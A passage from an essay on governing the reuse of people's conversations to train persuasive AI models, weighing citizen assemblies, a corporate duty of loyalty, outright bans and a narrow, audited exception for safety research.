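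Kyi and colleagues imagine a case that closely resembles the reuse of feedback. A start-up wants to buy photographs that people uploaded to various websites and use them to train a generative model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before anyone expected such models. The assembly refuses because the users couldn't have had this purpose in mind. The outcome is invented too, so the case illustrates the procedure, but a real assembly might decide differently. Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies' decisions could become codes of conduct under the GDPR, with a body to enforce them.

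The best objection to letting an assembly consent for contributors is that a majority can't consent for people who disagree. If an assembly represents 10 million contributors and 80% of its members approve of training sales agents, about 2 million contributors would probably have refused. Kyi and colleagues accept that their proposal reduces individual choice, and suggest letting people opt out. But most people keep default settings, so many who object would still be included. An assembly would be more useful for ruling out purposes, or deciding which ones require contributors to opt in, than for consenting on everyone's behalf.

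A duty of loyalty would limit what companies may do with data even after people agree to share it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that online companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use the sensitive things they learn about clients against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed a broader version, under which a company may not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust it. This duty would rule out adverse uses such as training an agent to sell a company's own users insurance they don't need, even if those users had ticked a consent box.

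In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection to giving companies a duty of loyalty to users. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and if the company earns its money by influencing users, they can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. A legislature could rank the duty to users first, but courts would then have to decide how much profitable persuasion a loyal company may use. The duty would also do little for an annotator who never entrusted anything to the developer, or for a listener who isn't its customer.

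A ban could protect those people too. Lawmakers, or the companies' common contract, could forbid certain training even with consent, such as any persuasion training on children's conversations. But it is hard to define what to ban. A ban on all persuasion training would prevent developers from training models for vaccination campaigns or for research into the danger, while a ban on "manipulative training" would let companies argue that their own training wasn't manipulative. Bans therefore work best for uses that an auditor can identify from the records, such as whose conversations a developer used or what it rewarded. Other uses would still need permission, and a duty of loyalty would give contributors some protection when that permission was too broad.

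### An exception for safety research

Some researchers build persuasive models to find out how dangerous such models could become. They could argue for an exception to the permission rule, because training only on volunteers' data may lead them to underestimate the risk, as in the earlier example of trusting and sceptical contributors. They may also be unable to find the contributors to old conversations to ask for permission.

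But a sales company could use the same reward model. Researchers who recruit their own participants also have little need for an exception, because they can ask for permission at the debriefing.

A narrow exception is easier to justify for existing conversations when nobody can reach the contributors. The committee could grant it on these conditions:

- Neither volunteers' conversations nor simulated listeners could answer the research question.
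- The data include nobody who refused persuasion training, no minors, and no conversations with people in distress.
- The researchers work where the data are stored, and the trained model never leaves, as the British data service UK LLC already requires.
- The company's product teams can't use the model, its scores or the conversations.
- The researchers publish how persuasive the model was, then delete it by an agreed date, and an auditor confirms the deletion.

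The fourth condition is the hardest to enforce when the researchers work for an AI company. Staff who have learned what makes a model more persuasive will remember it after they delete the model, and may later join a team that builds products. The committee should therefore demand more of a company that sells advertising than of a university, and might require the company to let outside researchers do the work.
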